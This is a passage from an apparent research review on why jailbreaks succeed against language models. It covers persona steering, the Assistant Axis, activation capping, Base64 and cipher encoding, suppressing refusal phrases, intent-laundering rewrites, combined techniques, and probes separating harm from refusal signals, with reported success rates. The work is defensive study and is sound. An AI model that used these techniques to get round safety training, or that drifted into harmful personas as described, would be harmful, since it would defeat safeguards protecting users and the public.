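An early experiment of this kind found that changing the persona a model attributed to the user increased compliance more than acting on refusal directly. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 13B Chat 100 harmful requests, reworded to be less blatant, and it answered 39% of them. Steering the model by subtracting a vector for refusal raised the figure to 42%. Subtracting a vector for a selfish user instead, so that the model treated the user as unselfish, raised it to 53%.

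Describing the user in the prompt worked less well than steering. The model answered 46% of requests when the prompt described the user as curious, 38% when it described them as altruistic, and 13% when it described them as unlawful.

To find out why the steering worked, Ghandeharioun and colleagues copied the altered activations into a new prompt that asked the model to explain the user's motives. When they had subtracted the selfish vector, the model gave charitable explanations. For example, it described a request for misinformation as a fictional study to get readers to think critically. The holistic view predicts this, since the model could still refuse requests it interprets as harmful but no longer interpret this one that way.

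The comparison with refusal now looks weak, though. Arditi and colleagues computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests and got far stronger effects than Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who built theirs from yes-or-no questions about refusing. The control vector that Ghandeharioun and colleagues used, for a user who prefers coffee to tea, raised the response rate to 45%. That is higher than with their refusal vector, which suggests that differences of a few points on 100 requests mean little.

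The selfish vector also pointed in nearly the same direction as the refusal vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.88, where 1 means identical. Some of this overlap probably came from the method, because vectors built from questions with the answer "yes" resembled each other regardless of topic. But the overlap means that subtracting the selfish vector could have weakened refusal as well as changed the user's persona. The charitable explanations are the more useful result, but they come from a single model.

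### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the model's own persona, on a much larger scale. This is the experiment with 275 roles mentioned earlier, which used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, they wrote five sets of instructions and combined each set with 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged whether each answer was in character, and the researchers dropped those that weren't.

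The researchers averaged the activations over the words of the remaining answers to get a vector for each role. The axis runs from the average role to the Assistant, and they computed it using only the roles that the model had fully adopted. A high position on the axis means the model is close to its default persona.

Subtracting averages will always give some direction, whether or not it is important in the model. Lu and colleagues therefore also looked for the direction along which the role vectors varied most. In all three models, this direction ran from characters like bards and ghosts at one end to consultants and reviewers at the other. It was close to the Assistant Axis, and the default Assistant was almost at the extreme. So the biggest difference between characters, as these models represent them, is roughly how much they resemble the Assistant.

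Much of this structure seems to predate post-training, as Marks and colleagues would expect. The main directions were nearly identical in the base and post-trained versions of Gemma. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants, and as friendly or helpful.

The researchers then ran 1,100 persona jailbreaks, covering 44 kinds of harm. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of cases produced harmful answers, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same models received the questions alone. The persona greatly raises this rate, but these figures don't show what it changes inside the model.

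Steering gives better evidence. Pushing the models towards the Assistant end cut harmful answers substantially, while refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. The models mostly kept answering but gave harmless answers instead. For example, when Llama 3.3 played an eco-extremist, it suggested vandalism and cyberattacks against polluting businesses, but after steering it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators.

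This result is hard to explain if the jailbreak only disabled refusal, because undoing the damage should then have brought refusals back. Instead, it brought back a character with different aims. This is the best evidence for the holistic view of persona jailbreaks. However, it shares a weakness with many experiments on the refusal direction, because steering towards the Assistant may make any answer less harmful, whatever caused the harm.

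In a case study, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading, and its position on the axis dropped as it began to comply. Ordinary requests for explanations moved it back up. Once its position had returned to the normal range, Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the runs, though it had consistently complied before. If a jailbreak works through the persona, it should wear off like this when the conversation starts to suit the Assistant again.

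### Persona drift

If leaving the Assistant persona removes its restraints, a model's position on the axis should predict harmful answers even when the persona has nothing to do with the harmful request. Lu and colleagues tested this with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, they assigned the model one of the 275 roles and asked an unrelated question. In the second, they asked a harmful question. The further a model had moved from the Assistant in the first turn, the more often it gave a harmful answer in the second, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers.

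That correlation is moderate. Squaring it shows that position on the axis accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harm, so other factors account for most of it.

Models can also move along the axis when nobody is trying to jailbreak them, and Lu and colleagues call this persona drift. The researchers had three other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding and writing. They drifted away when the user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature, and in some cases they ended up encouraging delusions or social isolation.

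Drift does not quite match the steady build-up of evidence in the mixture model. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the most recent message. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous position. The two accounts are still partly compatible, since a message late in a conversation reflects what came before it. But if a model responds mostly to the latest message, it is not giving every sentence in the conversation equal weight.

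### Activation capping

Steering adds the same push at every moment, including when the model is already behaving like the Assistant. Lu and colleagues designed a gentler method, activation capping, that acts only when the model strays too far:

h ← h − v × min(score − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, the score is the activation's position along v, and τ is the lowest score allowed (a minimum, despite the method's name). If τ is 3, an activation that scores 5 stays as it is, because min(2, 0) is 0. For an activation that scores 1, min(−2, 0) is −2, so the formula adds 2 × v and raises the score to 3.

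They applied capping at every token, simultaneously in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and in sixteen of Llama's 80. The best floor was the 25th percentile of the scores from the role-play data, close to the Assistant's typical position. By their account, capping cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%. The models did as well as before or slightly better on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. In the insider-trading conversation, Qwen still took the role but either refused or suggested legal alternatives.

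A 60% reduction still leaves many harmful answers when the starting rate is so high. *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, a summary of the research, reports that harmful answers fell from 83% to 41% in Qwen and from 65% to 33% in Llama, a reduction of about half. By either account, roughly a third or more of the jailbreaks still worked on models whose activations could not fall below the floor.

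Defenders of the holistic view can reply that one number is a crude measure of a persona. Lu and colleagues themselves doubt that a single direction captures everything about the Assistant, and suggest, plausibly, that some of it may be in the weights and never show up in the activations. The remaining harm could therefore come from parts of the persona that capping misses or from a separate effect on refusal, and this experiment can't distinguish the two.

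### Angels, demons and preferences

In the role-play data, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing the demon gives harmful answers more often. Distance from the Assistant opens up the possibility of harm, as Lu and colleagues put it, but the character's own traits, which the axis leaves out, also matter.

This counts against treating every departure from the Assistant as a jailbreak. It is much less of a problem for the broader holistic view, which holds that refusal depends on which character is speaking, so we would expect a demon to be more willing to do harm than an angel. Supporting this view would require some evidence from inside the model that a change of character changes more than the distance from the default Assistant.

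Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, asked Gemma 3 27B to choose between pairs of tasks and used its choices to calculate how strongly it preferred each of thousands of tasks. They then found a direction in the model's activations that predicted these preferences. When the model had its default persona, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower along this direction than harmless tasks on the same topics. When a prompt gave it an evil persona, the harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher.

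To check whether the direction was just picking up the wording of the evil prompt, Gilg and colleagues trained a similar predictor on a separate model that turns text into vectors. This predictor still scored the harmful tasks lower under the evil persona. The researchers also steered Gemma along the preference direction, which made the evil persona more evil. The same steering changed the Assistant's behaviour but did not make it measurably more evil.

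The evil persona appears to change what the model is inclined to do, including whether it refuses. Disabling refusal alone would not explain why harmful tasks moved from the bottom of the model's preferences to the top. However, most jailbreaks are less crude than asking for an evil character, so the result may not extend to a prompt that keeps the Assistant and gives it an excuse to comply.

In the same experiments, the direction that Gilg and colleagues found for the Assistant partly predicted the choices of every other persona they tested, including the evil one, and steering along it changed what each of them chose. The personas therefore share some of the model's internal processing. A jailbreak can bring in a new character with new preferences while much of the model's processing stays the same. The word "whole" is therefore too strong if taken literally, and this view differs less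 from the targeted view than the shop assistant's rehearsal suggests.

### Jailbreaks with no obvious character

Marks and colleagues accept that optimised suffixes seem hard for their account to explain, because they doubt that a model would expect the Assistant to be more willing to help someone who types gibberish. They argue that these strings exploit faults in the language model and distort its portrayal of the Assistant, much as getting an author drunk might make a character act strangely. Attackers often search for strings that make the reply open with agreement. From that opening, the model infers that the Assistant is complying and continues the reply accordingly.

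The second half of this answer is reasonable and agrees with the evidence that a response's first few tokens strongly influence the rest. But the first half concedes much of what the persona account was meant to explain. If the suffix causes a fault and the persona only comes in afterwards, then the fault explains why the jailbreak worked. The experiments that trace the effect of suffixes to the refusal direction describe that fault in far more detail than the persona account does. The account may also become unfalsifiable, because one could call any behaviour that doesn't suit the Assistant a fault in its portrayal.

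Encoded requests are also hard for this view to explain, because a harmful question in a cipher need not mention a character, a story or an excuse. If deciphering counts as a new context because the model is behaving like someone solving a puzzle, then almost any unusual prompt would count as one. To support that explanation, researchers would have to show that the cipher changes the model's preferences or its position on the Assistant Axis, and that reversing the change restores its caution.

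## The view that safety training does not reach the jailbroken prompt

Encoded requests are hard for the holistic view to explain, but they are the clearest case for the coverage view.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei and colleagues gave Base64 as their main example of mismatched generalisation, the gap between what a model learns in pretraining and what its safety training covers. Base64 is a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Large models learn it in pretraining, but safety examples are unlikely to include it. Similar gaps can exist for word substitutions, translation and unusual output formats.

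Their other explanation is competing objectives, which can arise without a gap in safety training. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. One of their jailbreaks asked the model to begin its reply with agreeable words. The instruction looks harmless, but following it makes a refusal much less likely. Another jailbreak banned the phrases that models usually use to refuse.

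Wei and colleagues argue that training itself creates this conflict. They point to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose reinforcement learning maximised roughly this quantity:

reward for the answer − β × departure from the base model + γ × fit to pretraining text

The β and γ terms keep the model close to what it learned in pretraining, so it gives up some reward, including reward for refusing. A larger model or more data would not remove that trade-off.

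### The 2023 experiments

Wei and colleagues tried 30 ways of presenting a request, including controls, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests for weaknesses, so safety training should have handled these requests well. They labelled the answers by hand.

When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 requests and Claude answered none. When the requests were encoded in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% and Claude 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear because it mostly couldn't decode Base64. It was safer than GPT-4 here only because it was less capable, as mismatched generalisation predicts.

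The jailbreaks based on competing objectives also behaved as expected. Asking for an agreeable opening worked on seven of the 32 requests with GPT-4, but asking for a neutral greeting worked on only two. Banning the usual refusal phrases worked on eight, and reversing those rules worked on none. These numbers are small, but the controls show that adding just any instruction wasn't enough.

Combining techniques was much more effective. The best combination for each model succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude. The success rates were 93% and 89% on 317 further requests that the researchers hadn't seen while designing the attacks. For each of the original 32 requests, at least one attack worked on each model.

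Claude v1.3 rejected every role-play jailbreak, including one that succeeded on 75% of requests with GPT-4. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. But Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, and it remained vulnerable to other techniques. The training seems to have taught Claude to refuse the role-play format, with little effect outside it.

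Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data or activations of these models, so their evidence for both explanations is indirect. Researchers still use the two categories. For example, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts attacks into these categories.

### How the failures map onto the other views

Competing objectives can fit either the targeted or the holistic view, depending on the prompt. An agreeable opening fits the targeted view because the tendency to continue outweighs the tendency to refuse, much as in Deng and colleagues' experiments on attention heads. Role-play fits the holistic view better. Wei and colleagues attribute its success partly to the model's training to follow instructions, but the instructions in a role-play prompt also tell the model which character to be.

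A request in Base64 doesn't trigger a refusal, even though the model's refusal mechanism may be intact and its persona may still be the Assistant.

Other cases of mismatched generalisation are less clear. Wei and colleagues include requests for the kind of article a disreputable website would publish, on the grounds that safety training probably never mentioned the site. The holistic view explains this case at least as well, because the model has to write as a different sort of author.

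Claude's resistance to role-play jailbreaks also complicates the claim that competing objectives are built into training. If more safety training can stop these jailbreaks, they depended at least partly on gaps in the earlier training.

### Harmful intent or alarming words

Safety training can also miss requests in plain English if the model learns the wrong cue from its examples. Suppose nearly every harmful request in training contains a word like "steal" or "bomb". The model could then score well by refusing any request containing such a word, without learning to recognise harmful intent in milder language.

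*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that public safety datasets would make this mistake easy because they rely heavily on openly incriminating phrases that real attackers would probably avoid. The datasets are also repetitive. In AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, over 45% were nearly identical to another request, and only 207 remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

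They then had a language model rewrite the requests to remove the alarming words but keep the harmful purpose and details. Averaged over ten models, the AdvBench requests succeeded 87.54% of the time after rewriting, compared with 3.86% before. For HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the success rate was 79.10%, up from 10.55%. On StrongREJECT, a dataset they had not used to design the method, it rose from 3.54% to 88.06%. The effect was large even in models with a reputation for safety, such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, where the rate on AdvBench rose from 1.93% to 82.61%.

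These striking results don't isolate the effect of alarming words. The rewriting also moved people, institutions and events into fictional settings such as a game world. On the holistic view, that change alone should increase compliance, and the reported rates combine the two changes. Another language model judged the answers, including whether a user could apply them in the real world. The researchers also turned reasoning off or kept it low, which leaves out a defence discussed later in this section.

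A method based on public datasets worked on models from many companies, so Golchin and Wetter infer that developers' private training data probably contain similar cues. That is plausible, but models could also fail in this way if they had learned a shortcut despite varied training data.

### The same request in a different task

Changing the task can also expose gaps in safety training. *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) tested 13 models on 1,442 harmful requests in several forms. The models gave harmful answers to plain requests at most 2.7% of the time. With six common jailbreaks, the rate ranged from 0.02% for Claude 3 Haiku to 47.07% for Mistral 7B.

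The researchers also showed each model requests with two possible answers, one harmful and one a refusal, and asked which was better. Llama 3 8B had failed on only 2.08% of plain requests and 7.37% of jailbreaks, but it got 66.08% of these questions wrong. Mou and colleagues suggest that developers design safety training for writing answers and neglect the task of judging them.

Part of this failure came from the format. When the prompt included three worked examples, Llama 3's error rate fell to 23.44%, so it already had much of the ability it needed. The measure also counted some refusals to answer as errors, although refusing makes a model less useful without endorsing the harmful answer. In Llama 2 13B, these refusals made up 13.87 percentage points of a 31.62% failure rate.

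*SG-Bench* reports two other findings that fit the competing views. The models' attention moved from the harmful request to the surrounding prompt, much as it does with optimised suffixes. Instructions that cast the model as an AI assistant also reduced jailbreak failures in Mistral 7B from 47.07% to 26.4%, as we would expect under the holistic view. We therefore can't infer what went wrong inside a model from its poor performance on an unfamiliar prompt.

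### Too many combinations to train on

Even if developers trained a model against every known technique, attackers could combine them. Twenty techniques make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. No training set could include every combination of every length, so protection has to come from something more general than memorising examples.

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, using three familiar techniques: an educational format, an expert role and an added self-assessment task. The educational format alone had a success rate of 14.3%. Combining all three raised it to 71.4%.

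However, the experiment is small, with 70 prompts in seven categories of harm. The reported percentages match success in one and five of the seven categories, so they are a coarse measure. The educational format and the self-assessment task also reached 71.4% without the expert role, so adding that role made no measurable difference. The main comparison gives a separate result for only one of the three techniques, so it doesn't establish that the model could resist each of them alone.

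Shida and colleagues take the result as support for mismatched generalisation. They also propose that several simultaneous tasks overload the model and leave less capacity for checking safety. If the problem is that safety training didn't cover these combinations of tasks, training on some combinations should at least protect against those ones, whereas an overloaded model might keep failing on them even after the training.

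### What carries over from plain refusals

The best way to test the coverage view is to control the training data and then try kinds of jailbreak that the data left out. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, using the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They fine-tuned the models on 5,000 harmful requests without jailbreaks, paired with refusals, and 30,000 helpful examples.

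They also trained versions of the same models to reason before answering. They gave GPT-4o a set of guidelines and had it reason through each harmful request in several steps, then refuse. They discarded examples that didn't follow the guidelines or didn't refuse. Before training, they removed the guidelines from the prompts, so the models had to learn to reason this way without being told to.

The table shows how often each attack succeeded. "Pretended cipher" is a prompt that refers to a cipher but doesn't use one. PAIR is an automated attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request.

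| Type of prompt | Refusal only, 8B | Refusal only, 70B | With reasoning, 8B | With reasoning, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Jailbreaks shared online | 45.5% | 70% | 4% | 4% |
| Pretended cipher | 58% | 94.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50% | 40% | 17% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 72% | 44% | 38% |
| PAIR | 96% | 94% | 68% | 58% |

The refusal-only models behave as the coverage view predicts. They refuse almost every plain request, but rewording the request in the past tense gets an answer 40% or 50% of the time. Training on more plain requests didn't reliably help. Increasing the harmful examples from 800 to 5,000 made the 8B model less vulnerable to the past tense but more vulnerable to persuasion and to jailbreaks shared online.

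Wang and colleagues explain this with an informal rule from research on how models transfer what they have learned to new data:

error on jailbreaks ≤ error on training data + distance between training data and jailbreaks + λ

The distance measures how differently the model represents the two sets of prompts, and λ is the error that would remain even if that model were trained as well as possible. Training on more plain examples mainly reduces the first term, which is already small. If that term is roughly the 8B model's 3.5% failure rate on plain requests, the other two must account for at least 88.5 of the 92 percentage points for persuasion. When the researchers plotted the refusal-only model's activations, jailbreaks looked closer to helpful requests than to plain harmful ones. In the reasoning model, most jailbreaks were closer to the plain harmful requests.

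The researchers also argue that refusal-only models have the knowledge to refuse jailbreaks but fail to use it consistently. They sampled many answers to each jailbreak and counted the model as safe if at least one answer was safe. With 64 samples per jailbreak, the success rate of persuasion attacks on the 8B model fell from 92% to 32%.

This test is very lenient. If a model gives a safe answer only 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one safe answer in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. The result shows that safe answers remain possible, but a model could pass the test and still answer unsafely nearly every time.

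### Reasoning about a policy

The reasoning models are good evidence that safety training can extend to new kinds of jailbreak. Their safety training used only plain harmful requests, yet two of the held-out attacks almost stopped working, but persuasion and PAIR still often succeeded. A guideline about invented roles and scenarios, added at inference time, cut PAIR's success rate on the 70B reasoning model from 58% to 4%. However, the researchers wrote that guideline after examining successful PAIR attacks, so PAIR was no longer a fully held-out test.

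Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI developed for its reasoning models, goes further by teaching the model the text of a safety policy. Researchers first put the relevant policy in the prompt and have a model reason about it and answer (OpenAI, *Deliberative alignment*, 2024). They then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune on these examples, so that the model learns the policy and how to apply it. Then, during reinforcement learning, a reward model with access to the policy scores the answers.

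One example suggests why this might help with unfamiliar prompts. A user gave OpenAI's o1 a request encoded in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, and told it not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the message, which put the request into a familiar form. It then identified the message as a request for help in evading the police, consulted the policy and refused.

Wei and colleagues warned in 2023 that newer models might learn to follow ROT13 without learning to refuse in it. GPT-4's replies to ROT13 requests were unclear 62% of the time. The o1 example shows that greater ability can also extend a model's safety, but it is only one example, and the developer chose it. OpenAI reports strong generalisation to unfamiliar situations but does not specify which types of jailbreak it held out of training.

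Whether reasoning has this effect depends on what the model reasons about. In *SG-Bench*, asking models to reason first usually made their safety judgements worse. Training on a policy is not a complete solution either, because gpt-oss-20b, the model that failed on combined techniques, had also been through deliberative alignment.

### Training on the answer

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes another approach, which makes the form of the request matter less. The paper begins with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 answered the one that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. It had learned to judge what the prompt implied about the user, even though the two answers would have been equally dangerous.

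In safe-completion training, the reward is therefore a product of two scores for the answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A detailed dangerous answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1. General information with safe alternatives might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.6. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing shift towards this kind of training.

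A model that learns to avoid dangerous details in its answers doesn't have to recognise as many of the prompts that could lead to them. OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The one with safe-completion training was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on openly malicious ones. GPT-5 was also 9 percentage points safer than o3 on ambiguous requests and 10 points safer on malicious ones, although the two models differ in many other ways.

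When the newer model did fail, its answers were usually less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

These tests used the biology prompts and about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, and didn't hold out any type of jailbreak. They show that training on answers helps when a user's purpose is unclear, but not whether it helps equally with a new cipher or an elaborate role-play.

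### More varied training

Developers can also add jailbreaks to the training data. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains a model to respond to a jailbroken request as it would to the plain one. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* applies the idea to 100 harmful requests with jailbreak versions written by PAIR, and tests the model on 100 different requests in the same format. The test uses new requests but the same type of jailbreak, so a good result would show that the training works on a type it covers.

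Wang and colleagues also compared the reasoning method with two existing versions of Llama 3 8B that were trained by altering their internal activations. One method, latent adversarial training, disturbs the activations during training so that the model learns to stay safe despite the disturbance. Persuasion succeeded on 2% of requests with this model and 4% with the other, compared with 26% for the reasoning method on the same base model. But latent adversarial training also reduced the model's score on XSTest, the benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful, from 95% to 80%. Because the researchers used finished models, they didn't control which attacks each model's training had included.

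Safety training on subjects unrelated to jailbreaks may even help against them. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues devoted 5% of a model's reinforcement learning to conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and caution. It outperformed a model trained on standard data with the same amount of computing power on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was also harder to steer towards bad behaviour with a prompt.

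In another version, all the added conversations were about health, and the model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health. Jagadeesh and colleagues link this to the idea that training selects a persona whose traits appear in many settings. If that is right, which prompts safety training reaches depends partly on the persona, and training the Assistant's character could protect against prompts that no one thought to include. They caution that they haven't yet isolated what caused the greater resistance to harmful prompts.

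### A rival view or a deeper explanation

The coverage view is often compatible with the other two, because it explains why training left a model vulnerable, while they explain what a prompt does to exploit that. For example, a role-play might work by changing the model's persona, and the new persona might comply because training seldom rewarded it for refusing. A gibberish suffix might suppress the refusal direction because training included no similar text.

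The coverage view conflicts with the other views when it implies that a jailbreak neither disabled refusal nor changed the model's whole context. In that case, a request in Base64 would not produce a strong refusal signal at any point in the prompt, and the model would stay close to its Assistant persona. If the signal rose when the model read the encoded request and fell just before the answer, the targeted view would be the better explanation. Hu and colleagues warn that an encoded request may never trigger their detector, but this doesn't settle which view is right.

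Coverage also seems to depend on the training method, not only on which prompts the training data include. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on the same subjects with six training methods and then tried five kinds of jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on mathematics, an average of 9.1% of attacks succeeded after direct preference optimisation and 6.8% after ORPO, a related method that also used pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The difference is modest and didn't appear in the other subjects.

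A bigger difficulty is that the view can explain any successful jailbreak after the fact, by saying that the prompt must have been outside the reach of safety training. To make a prediction, researchers need to measure how far a prompt is from the training data before they know whether the jailbreak works.

A prompt's surface appearance is a poor measure of that distance. Persuasion puts the request in ordinary English and an ordinary conversation, but it worked far better against the 8B refusal-only model than the pretended cipher did. Changing a request to the past tense alters very little of the text, and it still worked half the time. A defender of the coverage view could reasonably reply that training failed to cover certain reasons and situations, rather than certain formats. But that reply brings the view much closer to the holistic one, which is also about how the model interprets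 the situation.

Distance in the model's activations would be a better measure, provided that researchers calculate it in advance. If this distance didn't predict which jailbreaks succeed, the coverage view would lose much of its support. The view would also lose support if models kept complying with new harmful requests in a format that safety training had covered thoroughly, or if training against one type of jailbreak protected equally well against all the others. That last result would suggest that jailbreaks exploit a shared weakness rather than separate gaps.

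## Does a jailbroken model still recognise harm?

The targeted view predicts that recognition of harm survives a jailbreak, while the holistic view predicts that it often fades. Several research groups have measured this recognition, and their main findings conflict, partly because they measured it at different tokens and layers.

In these studies, a model recognises harm if its activations contain a pattern that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A model can have that pattern and still treat a harmful request as acceptable.

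### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their refusal direction represented refusal or harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by comparing the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template tokens. The model has read the full instruction by either point, but when the researchers removed the template tokens, models refused far fewer harmful requests. This suggested that refusal forms at the template tokens.

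A model's recognition of harm is hard to separate from its refusal because models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore studied harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, none of which contained a jailbreak. At the last token of the instruction, the model's internal representations grouped by harmfulness, so the representation of an accepted harmful instruction resembled that of a refused harmful one. At the end of the prompt, the representations grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. The researchers found no grouping by harmfulness at the neighbouring tokens they checked.

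Applying the difference-of-means method at that token gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is about 0.1, so the two are almost at right angles. However, adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal alone can't show that they represent different things.

To separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers asked models whether a user's request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. When asked about baking a cake, a model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not. When asked about making a bomb, the model answered "Certainly". This changed to "No" when the researchers either subtracted the harmfulness direction or added the refusal direction.

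The bomb question is more informative than the cake question. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have reinforced "Certainly". Instead it produced "No", which sounds like a refusal but here meant that the bomb was harmless. On the cake question, a direction that promotes the word "No" would keep the answer at "No" whatever happened to the model's judgement. In a discussion under their summary of the work, the researchers accepted that the name "refusal direction" describes only its effect, and that the direction may produce refusal words without any deeper decision to decline.

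When Zhao and colleagues tested jailbreaks, the refusal signal was weak overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some of the prompts. The targeted view predicts this result, but they report it only for "certain jailbreak methods".

### What a reading at the last token measures

In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) concluded nearly the opposite, that jailbreaks make models represent harmful prompts as safe. They tested seven jailbreaks on five Llama and Vicuna models. They mainly used probes, small classifiers that predict from a layer's activations whether a prompt is harmful. On ordinary prompts in Llama-2 7B, the probes were about 99% accurate from roughly the tenth layer onwards.

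The probes classified three of the jailbreaks as safe at every layer of that model: DeepInception, which uses nested fiction; ReNeLLM, which combines rewording with a new scenario; and CodeChameleon, which disguises the request as a coding task. The probes classified prompts from PAIR and AutoDAN as safe in about the first ten layers but harmful in the last ones. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery similarly found that jailbreaks tend to move a prompt's representation away from the harmful region.

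The early-layer readings are weak evidence because the probes only became reliable after those layers. The bigger problem is that He and colleagues took their readings at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by refusal. A probe could do very well there by detecting that the model is about to refuse.

The probes support the same conclusion. He et al. converted each probe's direction into the words it makes more likely. For two of the three types of probe, the safe end gave words like "Sure" and "certain", and the harmful end gave "cannot". He et al. take this as confirmation that the directions concern safety, but it is at least as strong evidence that they concern refusal.

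If so, much of the conflict disappears. DeepInception looks safe at the last token because the refusal signal is missing, which every view predicts for a successful jailbreak. This reading can't show whether the model recognised harm earlier in the prompt.

He and colleagues also identified an attention head in Llama-2 7B that promotes refusal words and another that promotes agreement. DeepInception cut the refusal head's activity to about a tenth of its usual level for harmful requests and raised the agreement head's activity to its level for harmless ones. Optimised suffixes left the refusal head at full strength but still activated the agreement head. Across the five models, the probes' "safe" readings correlated with the changes in such heads at 0.64 to 0.79. But they chose the heads using words from the probes' own directions, so some correlation was likely from the start. They caution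 that an accurate probe doesn't show that a model relies on the same information when it refuses.

Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B are most alike around layer 12 and separate in the later layers, so someone measuring in the middle of the model could easily mistake one for the other.

### Personas, rewriting and code

Chua and colleagues measured the harmfulness signal at the last token of the instruction and the refusal signal at a token just after it. They compared three jailbreaks: the persona prompt DAN, the rewriting attack PAIR, and CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task.

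The persona prompt lowered the refusal signal in Llama 3.1 8B but left the harmfulness signal high. The targeted view predicts this pattern, even though persona jailbreaks are the kind that the holistic view should explain best. The result doesn't refute the holistic view, because a character without scruples can still know that a request is harmful, so a change of persona need not hide the harm. Only a false excuse or an innocent-looking setting should hide it.

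PAIR had the opposite effect, pushing the harmfulness signal below the level for ordinary harmless prompts and leaving refusal active. Chua and colleagues suggest the rewritten requests resemble educational questions, which would mean the jailbreak changed how the model interpreted the request.

*JailbreakScope* offers some support for the measurement of an active refusal signal, because PAIR prompts in Llama-2 7B also kept refusal words highly probable up to the final layer. The two studies agree about PAIR only if the *JailbreakScope* probes detect refusal rather than harm. It is less clear why the model complied despite the refusal signal. One possible explanation is that some answers begin with a refusal and then help anyway, which He and colleagues saw with several jailbreaks.

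With CodeAttack, both signals were low, and the prompt looked much like a harmless one. This fits the coverage view, since the model seems not to have detected the harm in that format.

The paper is inconsistent about PAIR. Its list of contributions says that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but in its measurements on Llama, PAIR activates that direction. The abstract says that jailbreaks suppress either refusal or harmfulness, which matches the data better.

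The pattern was also less clear in Qwen 2.5 7B, where DAN and PAIR each produced moderate to high scores on both directions, so neither signal was really missing. CodeAttack prompts again looked harmless. These results show that jailbreaks can differ in what they suppress, but they cover only one jailbreak from each family, so they don't show that every persona prompt works like DAN.

### Recognition during the answer

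A jailbreak can disguise a request, but a harmful answer still contains harmful material. Chua and colleagues therefore looked for the same signals in the first 32 tokens of the answer. The model normally refuses harmful requests, so they suppressed its refusal direction to get harmful answers. They compared these with harmless answers to find a harmfulness direction for answers, and with refusals to find a refusal direction.

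Answers to DAN and PAIR prompts scored high on both directions, much like other harmful answers. So the model still represented the harm while writing its answer, even when PAIR had hidden it in the request. CodeAttack answers scored lower on harmfulness but were still distinguishable from harmless ones. Chua and colleagues conclude that recognition returns too late to change the course of the answer. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the opening tokens.

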